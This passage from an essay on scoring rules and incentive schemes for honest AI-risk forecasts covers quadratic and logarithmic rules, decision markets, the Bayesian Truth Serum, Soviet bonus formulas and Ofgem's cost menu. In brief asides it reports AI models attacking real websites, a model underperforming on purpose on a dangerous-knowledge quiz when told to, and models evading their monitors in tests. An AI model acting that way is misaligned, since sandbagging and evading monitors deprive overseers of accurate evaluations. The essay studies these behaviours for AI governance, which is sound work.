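The logarithmic rule does better because it depends on the ratio between probabilities as well as the gap. If c is the constant that scales the fine, the same lie adds about 0.036c to the expected fine, about 185 times what an equally wide gap just below 50% would add. To compare the two rules fairly, we can set c so that a developer who reported 0.01% before a catastrophe would owe the same fine under both. The lie then costs about 40 times as much under the logarithmic rule as under the quadratic one.

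A stake still causes shading under the logarithmic rule, but it scales all small risks down by about the same proportion. The developer's best report for a small risk is approximately p/(1 + b/c). If b equals c, a developer that believes the risk is 2% will report about 1%, and one that believes it is 0.2% will report about 0.1%. A developer that believes there is any risk will never report exactly zero, so readers can still learn something from its report.

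For the developer with a 2% belief and a loss of $1bn a point, keeping the shading to 0.1 point requires a c of about $1.9 trillion. The fine after a catastrophe would be $7.4 trillion, which is less than a sixth of the quadratic fine but still far more than a company could pay. Once a fine exceeds everything the company owns, making it larger has no effect, so the infinite fine that makes the logarithmic rule effective near zero could never be collected.

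Ranking developers and rewarding the most accurate one with publicity or a prize, which regulators might prefer to large fines, would make the problem worse. If two developers both believe a risk is 1%, one can report zero and win 99% of the time. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) studies ways to award a prize without encouraging such gambles. It shows that competitions that keep forecasters honest when their beliefs are fixed can still give them reasons to lie when one forecaster could learn something about the event from another's report.

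### Forecasters who can change the outcome

The proof that the quadratic rule is proper assumes that p is fixed. This is reasonable for weather forecasts, which Brier had in mind, but an AI developer can make its models safer or more dangerous after the forecast. Even an honest forecaster pays an average fine of kp(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%, so the developer can reduce its expected fine by making the event either less likely or nearly certain.

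For rare disasters, this influence is welcome. A developer that cuts a risk from 1% to 0.1%, and reports both figures honestly, reduces its expected fine by about 0.009k, or nearly $9m if the maximum fine is $1bn. That is about 90 times the penalty for understating the 1% risk a hundredfold. For risks this small, the quadratic rule gives a developer a much stronger reason to improve safety than to report the risk accurately.

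The incentive reverses if the event is more likely than not. Suppose a developer forecasts a 70% chance of at least one serious security incident next year. If it becomes so careless that an incident is 95% likely, and raises its forecast to match, its expected fine falls from 0.21k to under 0.05k. Normally the harm to the company from an incident would outweigh this saving, but a regulator would not want to rely on that.

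*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives starker examples. In a prediction market, where people trade on the outcome of events, someone who has bet that a terrorist attack will happen may gain by carrying one out. An employee who has bet against the release of a company's product may gain by sabotaging the product. According to *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019), the US Congress had the risk of encouraging attacks in mind when it stopped a proposed market on terrorism.

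Shi and colleagues worked out which proper scoring rules never reward an action that harms the person who asked for the forecast. For a single developer, one simple remedy is to add a flat fine of k if the incident happens. The fine does not depend on the report, so honest reporting remains the best policy. The honest developer's expected cost becomes kp(2 − p), which rises from p = 0 to p = 1, so the developer always expects to pay more if it makes an incident more likely.

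Shi and colleagues found that, in the worst case, a mechanism for n forecasters that never rewards harmful actions must pay about n times as much as one without this protection. Di and colleagues were more optimistic about cases where actions have their own costs. They modelled two employees working on a project and betting on whether it would succeed. If the cost or reward of working hard was within a certain range, the bets did not change how hard the employees worked, and both reported their beliefs honestly. If effort made no difference to their pay apart from the bets, they might slack off and misreport their beliefs.

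A developer can also change the recorded outcome without changing what happens. If it pays a fine for each incident that comes to light, it has a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic discovered its models' attacks on real websites only by searching old transcripts. If a scoring rule relied on companies' own incident reports, a company that never searched would have scored better.

Sometimes the forecast itself changes the outcome. Suppose a developer believes its model has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and a regulator responds to the report by demanding safeguards that reduce the risk to 0.1%. The developer's honest forecast now looks far too high, and its expected penalty is about 0.01k larger than if it had reported 0.1% under the same safeguards. A developer that foresees this will report the risk it expects after the regulator has acted, which doesn't help the regulator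 decide whether to demand safeguards.

One answer is to ask for a separate forecast of the risk under each possible decision, such as releasing the model as it is or releasing it with safeguards. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that this can introduce a new kind of manipulation, even if the forecaster cares only about its score. In one example, the forecaster reports probabilities that steer the user to the worse of two actions, because that action gives the forecaster a better expected score.

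Some rules prevent this steering, but in the paper's setting no proper rule gives the forecaster a positive reason to be accurate about the decision the regulator does not take. If the regulator demands safeguards, nobody will find out whether the original 10% was right.

### Scoring rules in the laboratory

Experiments also raise doubts about whether people respond to scoring rules as the theory predicts. In 2009, Armantier and Treich tested 301 current and former students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, and they published the results in 2013. The students in effect gave probabilities for 30 events involving dice, such as the total falling in a certain range. The researchers could calculate the true probabilities, so they could measure the error in each report.

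In the control group, a quadratic scoring rule paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9 at the time. Reports leaned towards 50%. For the simplest events, the fitted curve gives an average report of about 13% when the true probability was 5%, and about 84% when it was 90%. Risk aversion can explain this, because a report of 50% earns the same payment whatever happens, and cautious people will give up some of their average earnings for that certainty.

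Paying more made the bias worse. A second group could earn ten times as much, up to slightly more than a month's starting salary for a university graduate. The fitted curve for this group implies reports of about 35% for a 5% event and 67% for a 90% event. A third group received a flat fee. Their answers were more erratic but less biased, and their curve implies reports of about 7% and 88% for the same events.

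Other groups had a stake in the event: in addition to their score, they received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if it happened. This lowered their reports of likely events, and the larger bonus generally lowered them further. For a 90% event, the fitted curves imply average reports of about 79% with the small bonus and 74% with the large one. The students were apparently using the score as insurance, since reporting a lower probability would earn them a better score if the event didn't happen and they missed the bonus. Students who could bet on the events behaved similarly, and those who bet more on an event tended to understate its probability by more. Both effects were weaker than the theory predicted.

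The students had a stake in the event rather than in their report, since they received their bonus whatever they had said. An AI developer could have both kinds of stake, and the two could push its report in opposite directions. A cautious developer that would lose heavily in a catastrophe could insure itself by overstating the risk, since a high report reduces the fine if the catastrophe happens. The same developer might want to understate the risk to keep its customers. Anyone correcting its report would need to know the size of both stakes.

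Economists have proposed two main ways to deal with risk aversion. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes how to adjust the payments if the designer knows how the forecaster values money. For example, if the value of a payment to the forecaster rises with its square root, the designer can pay the square of the usual score. If the designer doesn't know how the forecaster values money, the designer can use the score to set the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize, rather than the size of a payment. A forecaster who wants the best chance of winning should then be honest, however cautious they are.

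In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the second method on students in Pittsburgh. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the students had to report the chance that it was red. The researchers had already told them this chance, such as eight in ten, so an honest report required no skill. Under the scoring rule, a student's chance of winning $8 depended on the report and on which urn the computer had picked. All the students read that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning.

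One group of 60 students also saw the exact chances of winning for each possible report. They gave a false figure 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% in another group of 60 who did not see the chances. The difference was larger when the true probability was not 50%, with 52.8% of reports false in the informed group and 20.3% in the other. When students in the informed group gave a false figure, they tended to shift it towards 50%.

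The incentives were very weak. If there was an 80% chance that the urn was red, an honest report gave the student an 84% chance of winning and a report of 70% gave an 83% chance, so a ten-point lie cost about eight cents on average. The odds on the screen also made the lie look attractive, because it raised the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn was blue and lowered it only from 96% to 91% if the urn was red. One student explained that answering 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

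The researchers gave a third group a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for each report. This reduced false reports, but when the true probability was not 50%, students still gave a false figure 39.8% of the time. A fourth group started without the numbers and learned about the payoffs from feedback after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed the wider experimental literature in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and concluded that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage honest reports in practice.

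Scoring rules can still be useful. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proper rules produced better reports than improper ones, and improper rules produced better reports than no incentive at all. The flat-fee result in Burkina Faso is an exception on bias, but not on noise. An AI company could hire somebody to calculate its best report, so it is less likely than a student to misunderstand the rule. But a company that understands the rule perfectly will also find the shaded report that suits it best. The students in these two experiments had only the score to gain from making an event sound unlikely.

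### Forecasters who believe their own figures

Like any incentive-compatible rule, a proper scoring rule cannot correct a sincere bias, but it could help indirectly by giving the developer a reason to investigate. Suppose a developer thinks its model is equally likely to carry no risk or a 4% risk, and a test would show which. Without the test, it would honestly report 2% and expect to pay 0.0196k under the quadratic rule. With the test, it would expect to pay nothing half the time and 0.0384k the other half, for an average of 0.0192k. The test would therefore save the developer 0.0004k on average, or $400,000 if the maximum fine is $1bn, so the scoring rule would justify the test only if it cost less than that.

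A biased developer may undervalue even this. If it is already almost certain that its model is safe, it will expect to learn nothing new from the test and to save close to nothing by running it. A developer that has a lot to learn from a test may therefore see little reason to pay for one.

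## Scoring reports when the outcome may never be seen

A scoring rule compares a forecast with what happened, but for the worst AI risks there may never be an outcome to compare it with. If the risk is one in 1,000 a year, a century will probably pass without a catastrophe. If one did happen, the company might be bankrupt and unable to pay a fine, or there might be nobody left to collect it. And if an alarming report leads a regulator to block the release, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

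A long wait can make a market price misleading even when the outcome will eventually be clear. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if no AI catastrophe has happened by then, and it sells for 90 cents. A trader who thinks it is worth 99 cents would expect to earn less than 1% a year by buying it, and could do better with a savings account. The price may therefore stay at 90 cents, implying a 10% risk, even if every trader believes the risk is 1%. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) attributes the poor accuracy of markets on distant events to this kind of opportunity cost. Paying interest on traders' bets reduces the problem, but some traders may still prefer to invest elsewhere.

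### Forecasts that decide whether they are tested

In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which people bet on what would follow from each of several choices. The decision-maker looks at the prices, makes a choice and cancels the bets on the alternatives.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how cancelling bets on the option not chosen can reward lying. A manager wants to hire whichever of two programmers, A or B, is more likely to finish a project on time. The market forecast is 60% for A and 80% for B. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert only raises A's figure to 70%, the manager still hires B, cancels the bets on A and pays the expert nothing. If the expert also lies by moving B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert earns a reward for improving the forecast for A.

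If a developer understates an AI model's risk and the regulator allows the release, a disaster can still expose the error. But an exaggerated forecast from a rival's consultant will go untested if the regulator blocks the release, because no one will see what the model would have done.

A *decision scoring rule* removes the expert's reason to steer the decision. The decision-maker chooses partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being chosen, and divides the score for the chosen option's forecast by the chance of choosing it. If the manager had a 5% chance of hiring A and hires A, the score for A's forecast is multiplied by 20. This offsets the low chance of hiring A, so the expert expects the same reward for improving A's forecast however unlikely the manager is to hire A.

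Chen and colleagues proved that without the randomness, honest reporting cannot always be strictly the best strategy. Suppose the manager will certainly not hire A, and two experts agree about B but disagree about A. Their pay can depend only on their reports and on B's performance. If one expert's honest report would earn more than the other's, the other expert can copy it. If both reports would earn the same, neither expert gains by telling the truth about A.

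An AI regulator would have trouble using this method. Suppose it blocks models with a reported risk above 5%, but releases one in 100 of them anyway. A maximum fine of $1bn would have to become $100bn for those releases, and releasing a smaller share would require an even larger fine. If a blocked model really had a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the regulator would accept a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster to keep forecasters honest. Chen and colleagues concede that even the manager in their example could not credibly promise to risk hiring the slower programmer. A regulator's promise to release a model that looks dangerous would be harder to believe and much harder to defend.

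The method is more practical when the random choice is harmless. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, had 162 social scientists bet on whether the results of 41 published experiments would hold up if someone repeated them. The researchers promised to repeat the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two of the other 17 at random, with larger payoffs for the random two. The results held up for 83% of the top group and 33% of the bottom group. The market forecast fairly well, but this doesn't show that the random choice kept the traders honest, and they had only $50 each to bet with.

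Other researchers have looked for ways to avoid the lottery. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), experts compete in a contest where one's gain is another's loss, and the decision-maker can then choose the best option. This requires at least two experts who know about the same model. Each can expect a score of zero, so someone would have to pay them separately for their work. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), experts report at the same time, so none can be sure what the decision will be. This uncertainty serves the same purpose as the lottery, but a developer whose report alone settles the decision doesn't have it.

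None of this deals with the developer's stake in the decision. Chen and colleagues assume that experts care only about their scores. Boutilier allows for a stake through compensation payments, but assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the decision. The mayor in Boutilier's example can see whether it rained even after moving the ceremony indoors, but a regulator that blocks a model doesn't learn what the model would have done.

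### Scoring answers against other answers

If no event will settle a question, an organiser can score each person's answer against everyone else's. Paying people to agree with the majority would be simple, but anyone who expected to be in the minority would hide their opinion. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT published a method that avoids this, the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the respondents will choose each answer. The organiser then scores every answer:

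score = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n predictions. An answer scores above zero if it is more common than the average prediction. The full method also uses a logarithmic scoring rule to reward accurate predictions.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, imagine a survey that asks whether people have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have will tend to give a higher estimate of how common this is than people who haven't. They therefore expect the average prediction of "yes" answers to be too low, which would make "yes" surprisingly common. People who haven't exaggerated likewise expect "no" to be surprisingly common.

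Suppose a regulator asks 100 experts whether a model's risk of causing a disaster is above 1%. The experts all know that either 60 or 20 of them will think so, depending on how many warning signs the model has shown, and they start out thinking the two cases equally likely. An expert who thinks the risk is above 1% will now put the chance of the 60 case at 75%, and predict 50 "yes" answers on average. An expert who disagrees will put it at a third, and predict about 33. If the 60 case is the real one and everyone is honest, the scores are:

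| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 42.5% | +0.34 |
| No | 40% | 56.1% | −0.34 |

In the 20 case, "yes" scores −0.59 and "no" scores +0.24. An expert who believes "yes" doesn't know which case is real, but expects to score 0.11 by answering honestly and −0.19 by lying. An expert who believes "no" expects 0.05 from honesty and −0.28 from lying. Both therefore expect to score higher by answering honestly, and the regulator can score them without ever finding out whether the model was dangerous.

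### What honesty depends on

The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs, updates them correctly and expects the others to be honest. It also assumes so many respondents that no single answer matters. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that shared starting beliefs are necessary for honesty in self-resolving prediction markets, a related design for questions that no outside event will settle. Even when all the proof's assumptions hold, there are also equilibria in which people do not tell the truth.

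The method works less well when the developer has secret evidence. Suppose it has seen the same public signs as the experts who answer "no", but a private test has convinced it that the risk is above 1%. If the test has no bearing on what outsiders have noticed, the developer will expect the same answers from them as the "no" experts do. It then expects a score of −0.28 for truthfully answering "yes" and 0.05 for falsely answering "no". The method draws out opinions that others are likely to share, but a regulator most needs to hear what only the developer knows.

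Collusion can also make lying pay. Suppose 60 experts would honestly answer "yes", but ten of them secretly agree to answer "no" and predict the new totals correctly. "Yes" still scores higher, at 0.16 against −0.12 for "no". If 30 of them collude, "no" scores 0.12 and "yes" scores −0.20. The 30 experts who still honestly answer "yes" now lose money, and so would any colluder who went back to telling the truth.

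### Tests with invented words and films

Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking people which names, terms and brands they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognise one was lying, careless or mistaken. In the first experiment, some of the 133 participants could win $25 by scoring in the top third under the truth serum, while others could win it only by luck. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. The table shows the share of invented items participants claimed to recognise.

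| How people could win $25 | No payment for claims | 10 cents per claim |
|---|---|---|
| By luck | 20% | 42% |
| By a high truth score | 14% | 14% |

The truth serum removed the entire effect of paying people to exaggerate, and hardly changed how many real items they recognised. In a second experiment, people earned 25 cents for each item they claimed to know and saw their payment after each one. They claimed to know 55% of the invented items without the truth serum and 16% with it.

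These people might have answered honestly only because they believed the instructions that honesty would earn them more money. To check, Weaver and Prelec paid another 27 people according to their scores, without explaining the scoring or asking for honesty. These people claimed to know fewer invented items as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the payments themselves. In another experiment, people who had signed an oath to tell the truth and earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to know claimed 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for those under the truth serum.

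Weaver and Prelec designed their payments so that honesty would be expected to earn more than lying. In the first experiment, the chance of the $25 prize was worth about $8.33, while someone who claimed to recognise everything would have gained only about $4.17 more than an honest person. An AI developer might gain far more from lying than a regulator could pay for the truth. Barrage and Lee had earlier asked people what they would pay for public goods, and found that the truth serum reduced exaggeration but did not eliminate it.

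The scores also depended on how honest the rest of the group was, so the truth serum can reward exaggeration once enough people exaggerate. Weaver and Prelec calculated the scores it would have given to people they had paid only to exaggerate. In that group, claiming to know an invented item would have scored +0.23 on average, compared with +0.08 for denying it.

The truth serum also doesn't correct honest mistakes. Under it, 54% of people still claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", and 43% claimed to know a nonexistent third *Sister Act* film. Both resemble real things, and these people probably believed what they said. If most AI experts sincerely underestimated a danger, the truth serum would pay them to report the underestimate.

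### A disaster fee set by survey

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes using the truth serum to charge developers for risks that no insurer could cover. Anyone training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to pay the government a fee for each training run, and in return the government would take on the cost of a disaster. Because developers pay in advance, the fee can affect their behaviour even if a catastrophe would leave nobody to sue.

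A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its probability in a regular survey. If the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1%, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1bn. Trout contrasts this with the American scheme for nuclear power stations, which set fees by multiplying a plant's maximum output by a fixed rate, so an operator could not reduce its fee by running the plant more safely.

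A developer has a reason to understate the risk in such a survey, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. One of Trout's remedies is to make the truth serum payments much larger. Suppose that in the 100-expert example, the agency treats "yes" as a 2% risk of a $1 trillion disaster and "no" as zero, then averages the answers. A developer that changes its answer from "yes" to "no" cuts the average by 0.02 percentage points and its fee by $200m. Lying lowers its expected score by 0.30, so the agency would have to pay about $660m per point to keep it honest. An academic paid at the same rate could lose nearly $400m by honestly answering "yes" in the 20 case, so the agency would need a much lower rate for everyone else.

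Trout's other remedy is to leave out a developer's own answer when setting its fee. Developers could still keep fees down by all agreeing to report low risks, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, because a higher report raises its competitors' fees. The same motive could also lead a developer to exaggerate the risks. The remedy also excludes what a developer knows about its own model from the calculation of its fee, although Trout wants developers in the survey partly for their private information.

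Most respondents would have to be independent experts, because the truth serum rewards honesty only if people expect most others to be honest. Developers would expect each other to lie, but a few of them could not change the scores much among many honest respondents. In the example above, collusion failed with ten colluders out of 100 but succeeded with 30. Trout would also fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers, and ban respondents from polling experts shortly before the survey, so that they base their predictions on their own opinions. However, independent experts usually know less about unreleased models, so they may outvote the best-informed respondents.

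Trout acknowledges that the truth serum needs more testing and cites the experiments by Weaver and Prelec as encouraging. Those experiments used students and online volunteers, small payments, and questions about what people recognised. They do not show whether the method would work on companies with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, or on probabilities far below 1%. Because the truth serum scores multiple-choice answers, the agency would have to divide such probabilities into ranges. A developer could bias its estimate slightly without changing its answer if the ranges were wide, but narrowing them would leave few people choosing each answer and make the scores erratic.

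### Scoring something that can be known sooner

A regulator could instead score developers on their forecasts of a *proxy*, an outcome that is related to the risk and that the regulator will know within months. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, show that this can remove the need for a lottery. The decision-maker must be able to verify the proxy, which must also be correlated with what they care about. In their simplest design, the decision-maker has some private evidence, and the experts forecast what it shows.

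An AI regulator could apply this by running a secret test on every model before release and fining the developer according to how badly it predicted the result. The test would happen whether or not the regulator then allowed the release, so the developer could not avoid being scored by influencing that decision. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulation of their design, computer agents learned to perform about as well as a statistical model with access to all their information, but the agents had no stake in the decision.

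The weaker the proxy, the larger the fines must be to deter shading. In the simulation, each piece of evidence was favourable two-thirds of the time for a good option and one-third of the time for a bad one. A three-point change in someone's belief about the option therefore changes their forecast of the evidence by only one point. Under the quadratic rule, the expected fine for shading is proportional to the square of the change, so it would be a ninth of the fine if the regulator could score the belief directly. If a security incident is 30% likely with a dangerous model and 20% likely with a safe one, the fine falls to a hundredth. The regulator could make up for this by scoring a hundred separate forecasts of the same kind, which is possible with tests but not with catastrophes.

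Incident counts are a poor basis for scoring reports if the developer does the counting, because it has a reason not to look for incidents. A high count may also reflect good monitoring rather than unusually dangerous models.

Later evaluations are harder to hide if an outsider runs them. OpenAI could have forecast how many of Irregular's 226 hacking challenges Astra would solve, and the result would soon have been public. But such a test measures only what a model can do, and the chance of a disaster also depends on the safeguards and on who uses the model. The developer can also influence the result. Astra did much worse on a quiz about dangerous knowledge when OpenAI told it to underperform.

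Trout makes a similar criticism of Gabriel Weil's 2024 proposal that courts award extra damages for smaller harms correlated with uninsurable ones. Trout doubts that such harms would be easy to find or that courts would estimate the correlations consistently, and suspects that developers might prefer to spend money on lawyers. With no AI catastrophes to study, nobody can measure these correlations directly. The correlations may also weaken once money depends on them, because a developer that pays for every minor incident will concentrate on preventing those, even if a catastrophe would have a different cause.

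The best proxies are probably failures that would have to occur on the way to the disaster. For loss of control, a regulator could ask developers to forecast how often a model will evade its monitor when told to. Outside testers could run this test hundreds of times and publish the results within weeks. The results would not show how likely the model is to try to evade its monitor without being told to.

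## Budgets, utilities and banks: self-estimates tested against results

Factory managers, electricity companies and banks have all had to give forecasts to planners or regulators who would later see the results. The forecasters gained by biasing their forecasts, so the planners and regulators used formulas meant to reward honest forecasts more than biased ones. In most of these cases, the planner or regulator had also created the incentive to bias the forecast. This makes the incentive easier to measure and offset than an AI developer's, which comes from customers and investors.

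### A bonus for choosing the right target

Soviet factory managers earned bonuses for meeting production targets, so they had a reason to tell planners that their factories could produce very little. In 1971 the planners began to introduce a different formula, which Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed. The planners propose a target T and a bonus B for meeting it. The manager then chooses another target, F, which can be higher or lower. If the factory produces y, the bonus is

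B + β(F − T) + α(y − F) if output reaches the chosen target, and

B + β(F − T) − γ(F − y) if it falls short.

The manager earns β for each unit added to the target in advance, but only α for each unit produced beyond the target, and loses γ for each unit of shortfall. The formula works if α < β < γ. Soviet guidelines set α at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above β.

Suppose the planners propose 100 tractors and a bonus of 1,000 roubles, and set α, β and γ at 7, 10 and 13 roubles. The manager knows the factory can make 120.

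| Target the manager chooses | Planned bonus | Adjustment after producing 120 | Final bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | +140 | 1,140 |
| 110 | 1,100 | +70 | 1,170 |
| 120 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 130 | 1,300 | −130 | 1,170 |

The manager earns most when the target is honest. If the bonus for meeting any target were fixed at 1,000 roubles, the manager would earn 1,140 roubles by persuading the planners to ask for 100 tractors and only 1,000 by admitting that the factory could make 120. The payment of β removes this advantage, as the compensation payments do in Boutilier's scheme. The planners can work out the right compensation because they wrote the bonus rules.

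When output is uncertain, raising the target by one unit earns β for certain. It costs α if the factory would have beaten the target anyway, and γ if it would have missed. The manager should therefore keep raising the target until the chance of meeting it falls to

(γ − β) ÷ (γ − α).

In the tractor example this is 3/6, so the manager chooses a target with an even chance of success. If the penalty γ were 20 roubles, the manager would choose a target with a 77% chance. Planners can therefore get more cautious forecasts by raising the penalty where a shortfall would be especially harmful, such as in a factory that supplies parts to many others. Managers who dislike risk will choose lower targets than the formula predicts.

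Weitzman found the scheme clever but pointed out that it covers only one period. If planners base next year's target on this year's output, a factory that performs well will face a harder target. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. The Soviet reform tried to weaken it by fixing the targets and payments for five years at a time, although planners could change them in extraordinary circumstances. Weitzman noted that the authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier bonus schemes to reduce differences between factories. Economists usually blame the ratchet effect for the reform's failure.

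### Padded budgets in experiments

Companies have a similar problem when employees help set their own budgets. An employee who expects to make 120 units but agrees to a budget of 100 has built in 20 units of *slack*. In an experiment by Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988), people played subordinates who agreed on a budget with a superior and then did a production task. Some worked under a truth-inducing pay scheme like the Soviet one, and others under a scheme that rewarded slack.

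The truth-inducing scheme significantly reduced slack when the superior did not know how well the subordinate could perform, but not when the superior did know, presumably because the subordinate then had little to hide. Even under schemes that rewarded slack, people in these experiments typically built in much less than would have earned them the most.

Attitudes to risk also affected budgets, as Weitzman's theory predicts. *Risk Preferences in Participative Budgeting* (1992) cites preliminary evidence, including Waller's *Slack in participative budgeting* (1988), that people who disliked risk built in more slack than people who were indifferent to it. A cautious employee may therefore submit a low budget partly as insurance.

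### Sales forecasts at a drug company

Scheele's 2017 thesis, *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm*, provides the best field evidence on forecasts within a firm. It extends a paper Scheele wrote with Thonemann and Slikker. Scheele studied a large European drug company whose product managers forecast demand three months ahead. The managers earned bonuses for sales and faced no penalty for bad forecasts, so they asked for too much stock to avoid running out. Other staff had to cancel orders or destroy expired medicines.

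In January 2010 the company's sales unit in one country added forecast accuracy to the product managers' bonus targets. Accuracy counted for 6% of a bonus worth about 12% of annual salary, so less than 1% of salary depended on it. Scheele compared the year before the company announced the project with the year after the new bonuses began.

| | Forecasts that were too high, before | After | Average accuracy, before | After |
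|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription medicines | 58.0% | 52.6% | 71.0% | 72.2% |
| Consumer products | 68.6% | 55.4% | 55.2% | 62.6% |

The bias shrank in both groups of products, but the new bonuses may not have been the reason. In the six months between the announcement and the start of the bonuses, the share of forecasts that were too high had already fallen to 48.6% for prescription medicines and 61.1% for consumer products. Seasonal demand may have affected those months, and the company had no comparison group. The head of product management thought that having to discuss forecasts with a boss mattered most, since nobody likes to admit missing a target.

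Scheele then tested the incentives on 64 students. Half played salespeople, who saw private information about demand and sent a forecast. The other half played production planners, who used the forecast to decide how much to order. Expected demand averaged 100 units, and the salespeople always earned a bonus for each unit sold. The table shows how far their forecasts exceeded the figure they had seen. All payments are in the experiment's own currency.

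| Sales bonus per unit | Penalty per unit forecast too high | Penalty per unit forecast too low | Average inflation (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 40.7 |
| 14 | 3 | 3 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 7 | 7 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | −16.7 |

Equal penalties for forecasting too much and too little reduced the inflation but didn't eliminate it, because the salespeople still gained from larger orders. A slightly higher penalty for forecasting too much nearly eliminated it. The extra penalty offsets the forecaster's known gain from exaggerating, which is the same idea as the Soviet payment of β.

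Salespeople who cared only about money would have inflated their forecasts by 38.4 units under the 6-and-4 penalties and been honest under the 10-and-0 penalties. But the students behaved as though a penalty mattered about 3.6 times as much as a bonus of the same size and lying was unpleasant. Scheele used these estimates to design two new sets of penalties and tested them on 32 new people. Average inflation was −0.2 units under one set and 3.6 under the other.

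This is encouraging for managers who want honest forecasts from their staff, but modest penalties would probably work less well on a company, which can hire someone to calculate which forecast would be most profitable.

### A menu for electricity companies

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, dealt with companies that probably did make such calculations. Gas and electricity networks are monopolies, so Ofgem decides in advance how much each company may spend and recover from its customers. A company that spends less than its allowance keeps part of the difference, so it has a reason to forecast high costs, obtain a large allowance and then underspend.

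Ofgem responded with the Information Quality Incentive, a menu of contracts. A company chose a contract by submitting its cost forecast, which Ofgem compared with its own estimate. A company with a low forecast received an upfront reward and kept a larger share of any savings, while one with a high forecast received a larger allowance but also an upfront penalty and a smaller share of savings.

The figures below come from the menu Ofgem used in 2014 for local electricity networks, as reported in *British Gas Trading Limited* (2015) by the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator. They show the company's gain or loss in £m for every £100m of Ofgem's own cost estimate. The best result in each row is in bold.

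| Company actually spends | Forecasts 100 | Forecasts 110 | Forecasts 120 | Forecasts 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **1.7** | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| 110 | −4.3 | **−4.1** | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| 120 | −10.3 | −9.6 | **−9.3** | −9.6 |
| 130 | −16.3 | −15.1 | −14.3 | **−14.1** |

In every row, the company does best if it forecasts what it will actually spend. Suppose it forecasts £110m and spends £100m. Ofgem gives its own estimate three-quarters of the weight and the company's forecast one-quarter, so the allowance is £102.5m. The company keeps 55% of the £2.5m it saves (about £1.4m) and receives an upfront reward of £0.1m. An honest forecast of £100m would earn it £1.7m. Without the upfront payments, the company would gain nothing by forecasting honestly and £3.4m by forecasting £130m.

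Like the quadratic scoring rule, the menu has the weakness that small lies cost very little. Exaggerating by £10m costs this company only £0.2m. Ofgem's workshop slides, *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), gave a more striking example from the menu for gas distribution. A company that spent £85m would have earned £12.4m if it had forecast £85m and £12.1m if it had forecast £105m, so overstating its costs by almost a quarter would have lost it £0.3m.

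The calculation also assumes that a company cannot influence Ofgem's own estimate. But Ofgem based its estimates for local electricity networks on a comparison of the companies' submitted costs, so companies could have raised the standard they were judged against by exaggerating. If a company that will spend £100m could push Ofgem's estimate from £100m to £105m, it would receive about £3m more under the menu, far more than it would lose by exaggerating its forecast slightly. No single company could easily move the estimate that much, but all of them gained if it rose.

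### Why Ofgem replaced the menu

More than halfway through the price controls for three of the four sectors, Ofgem found that the companies had systematically forecast higher costs than they now expected to incur. The gaps ranged from 1% to 23%, depending on the sector and group of companies. Ofgem acknowledged that some of the savings could be real improvements in efficiency, but suspected that companies had also submitted forecasts above what they expected to spend. It could not separate the two, because exaggerating costs by 10% and making a real 10% saving produce the same figures.

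The figures show that the menu didn't eliminate the gap, even though an honest forecast was, on paper, each company's best choice. The menu may still have reduced the exaggeration, but nobody ran the same price controls without it for comparison.

Ofgem had also weakened the penalties after the companies submitted their forecasts. In 2014 it lowered its estimates of efficient costs late in the process, which would have left none of the five groups of electricity companies still under review with a reward. It then moved the cut-off so that the better forecasters would get one, which reduced the groups' total net penalties from about £290m to £3m.

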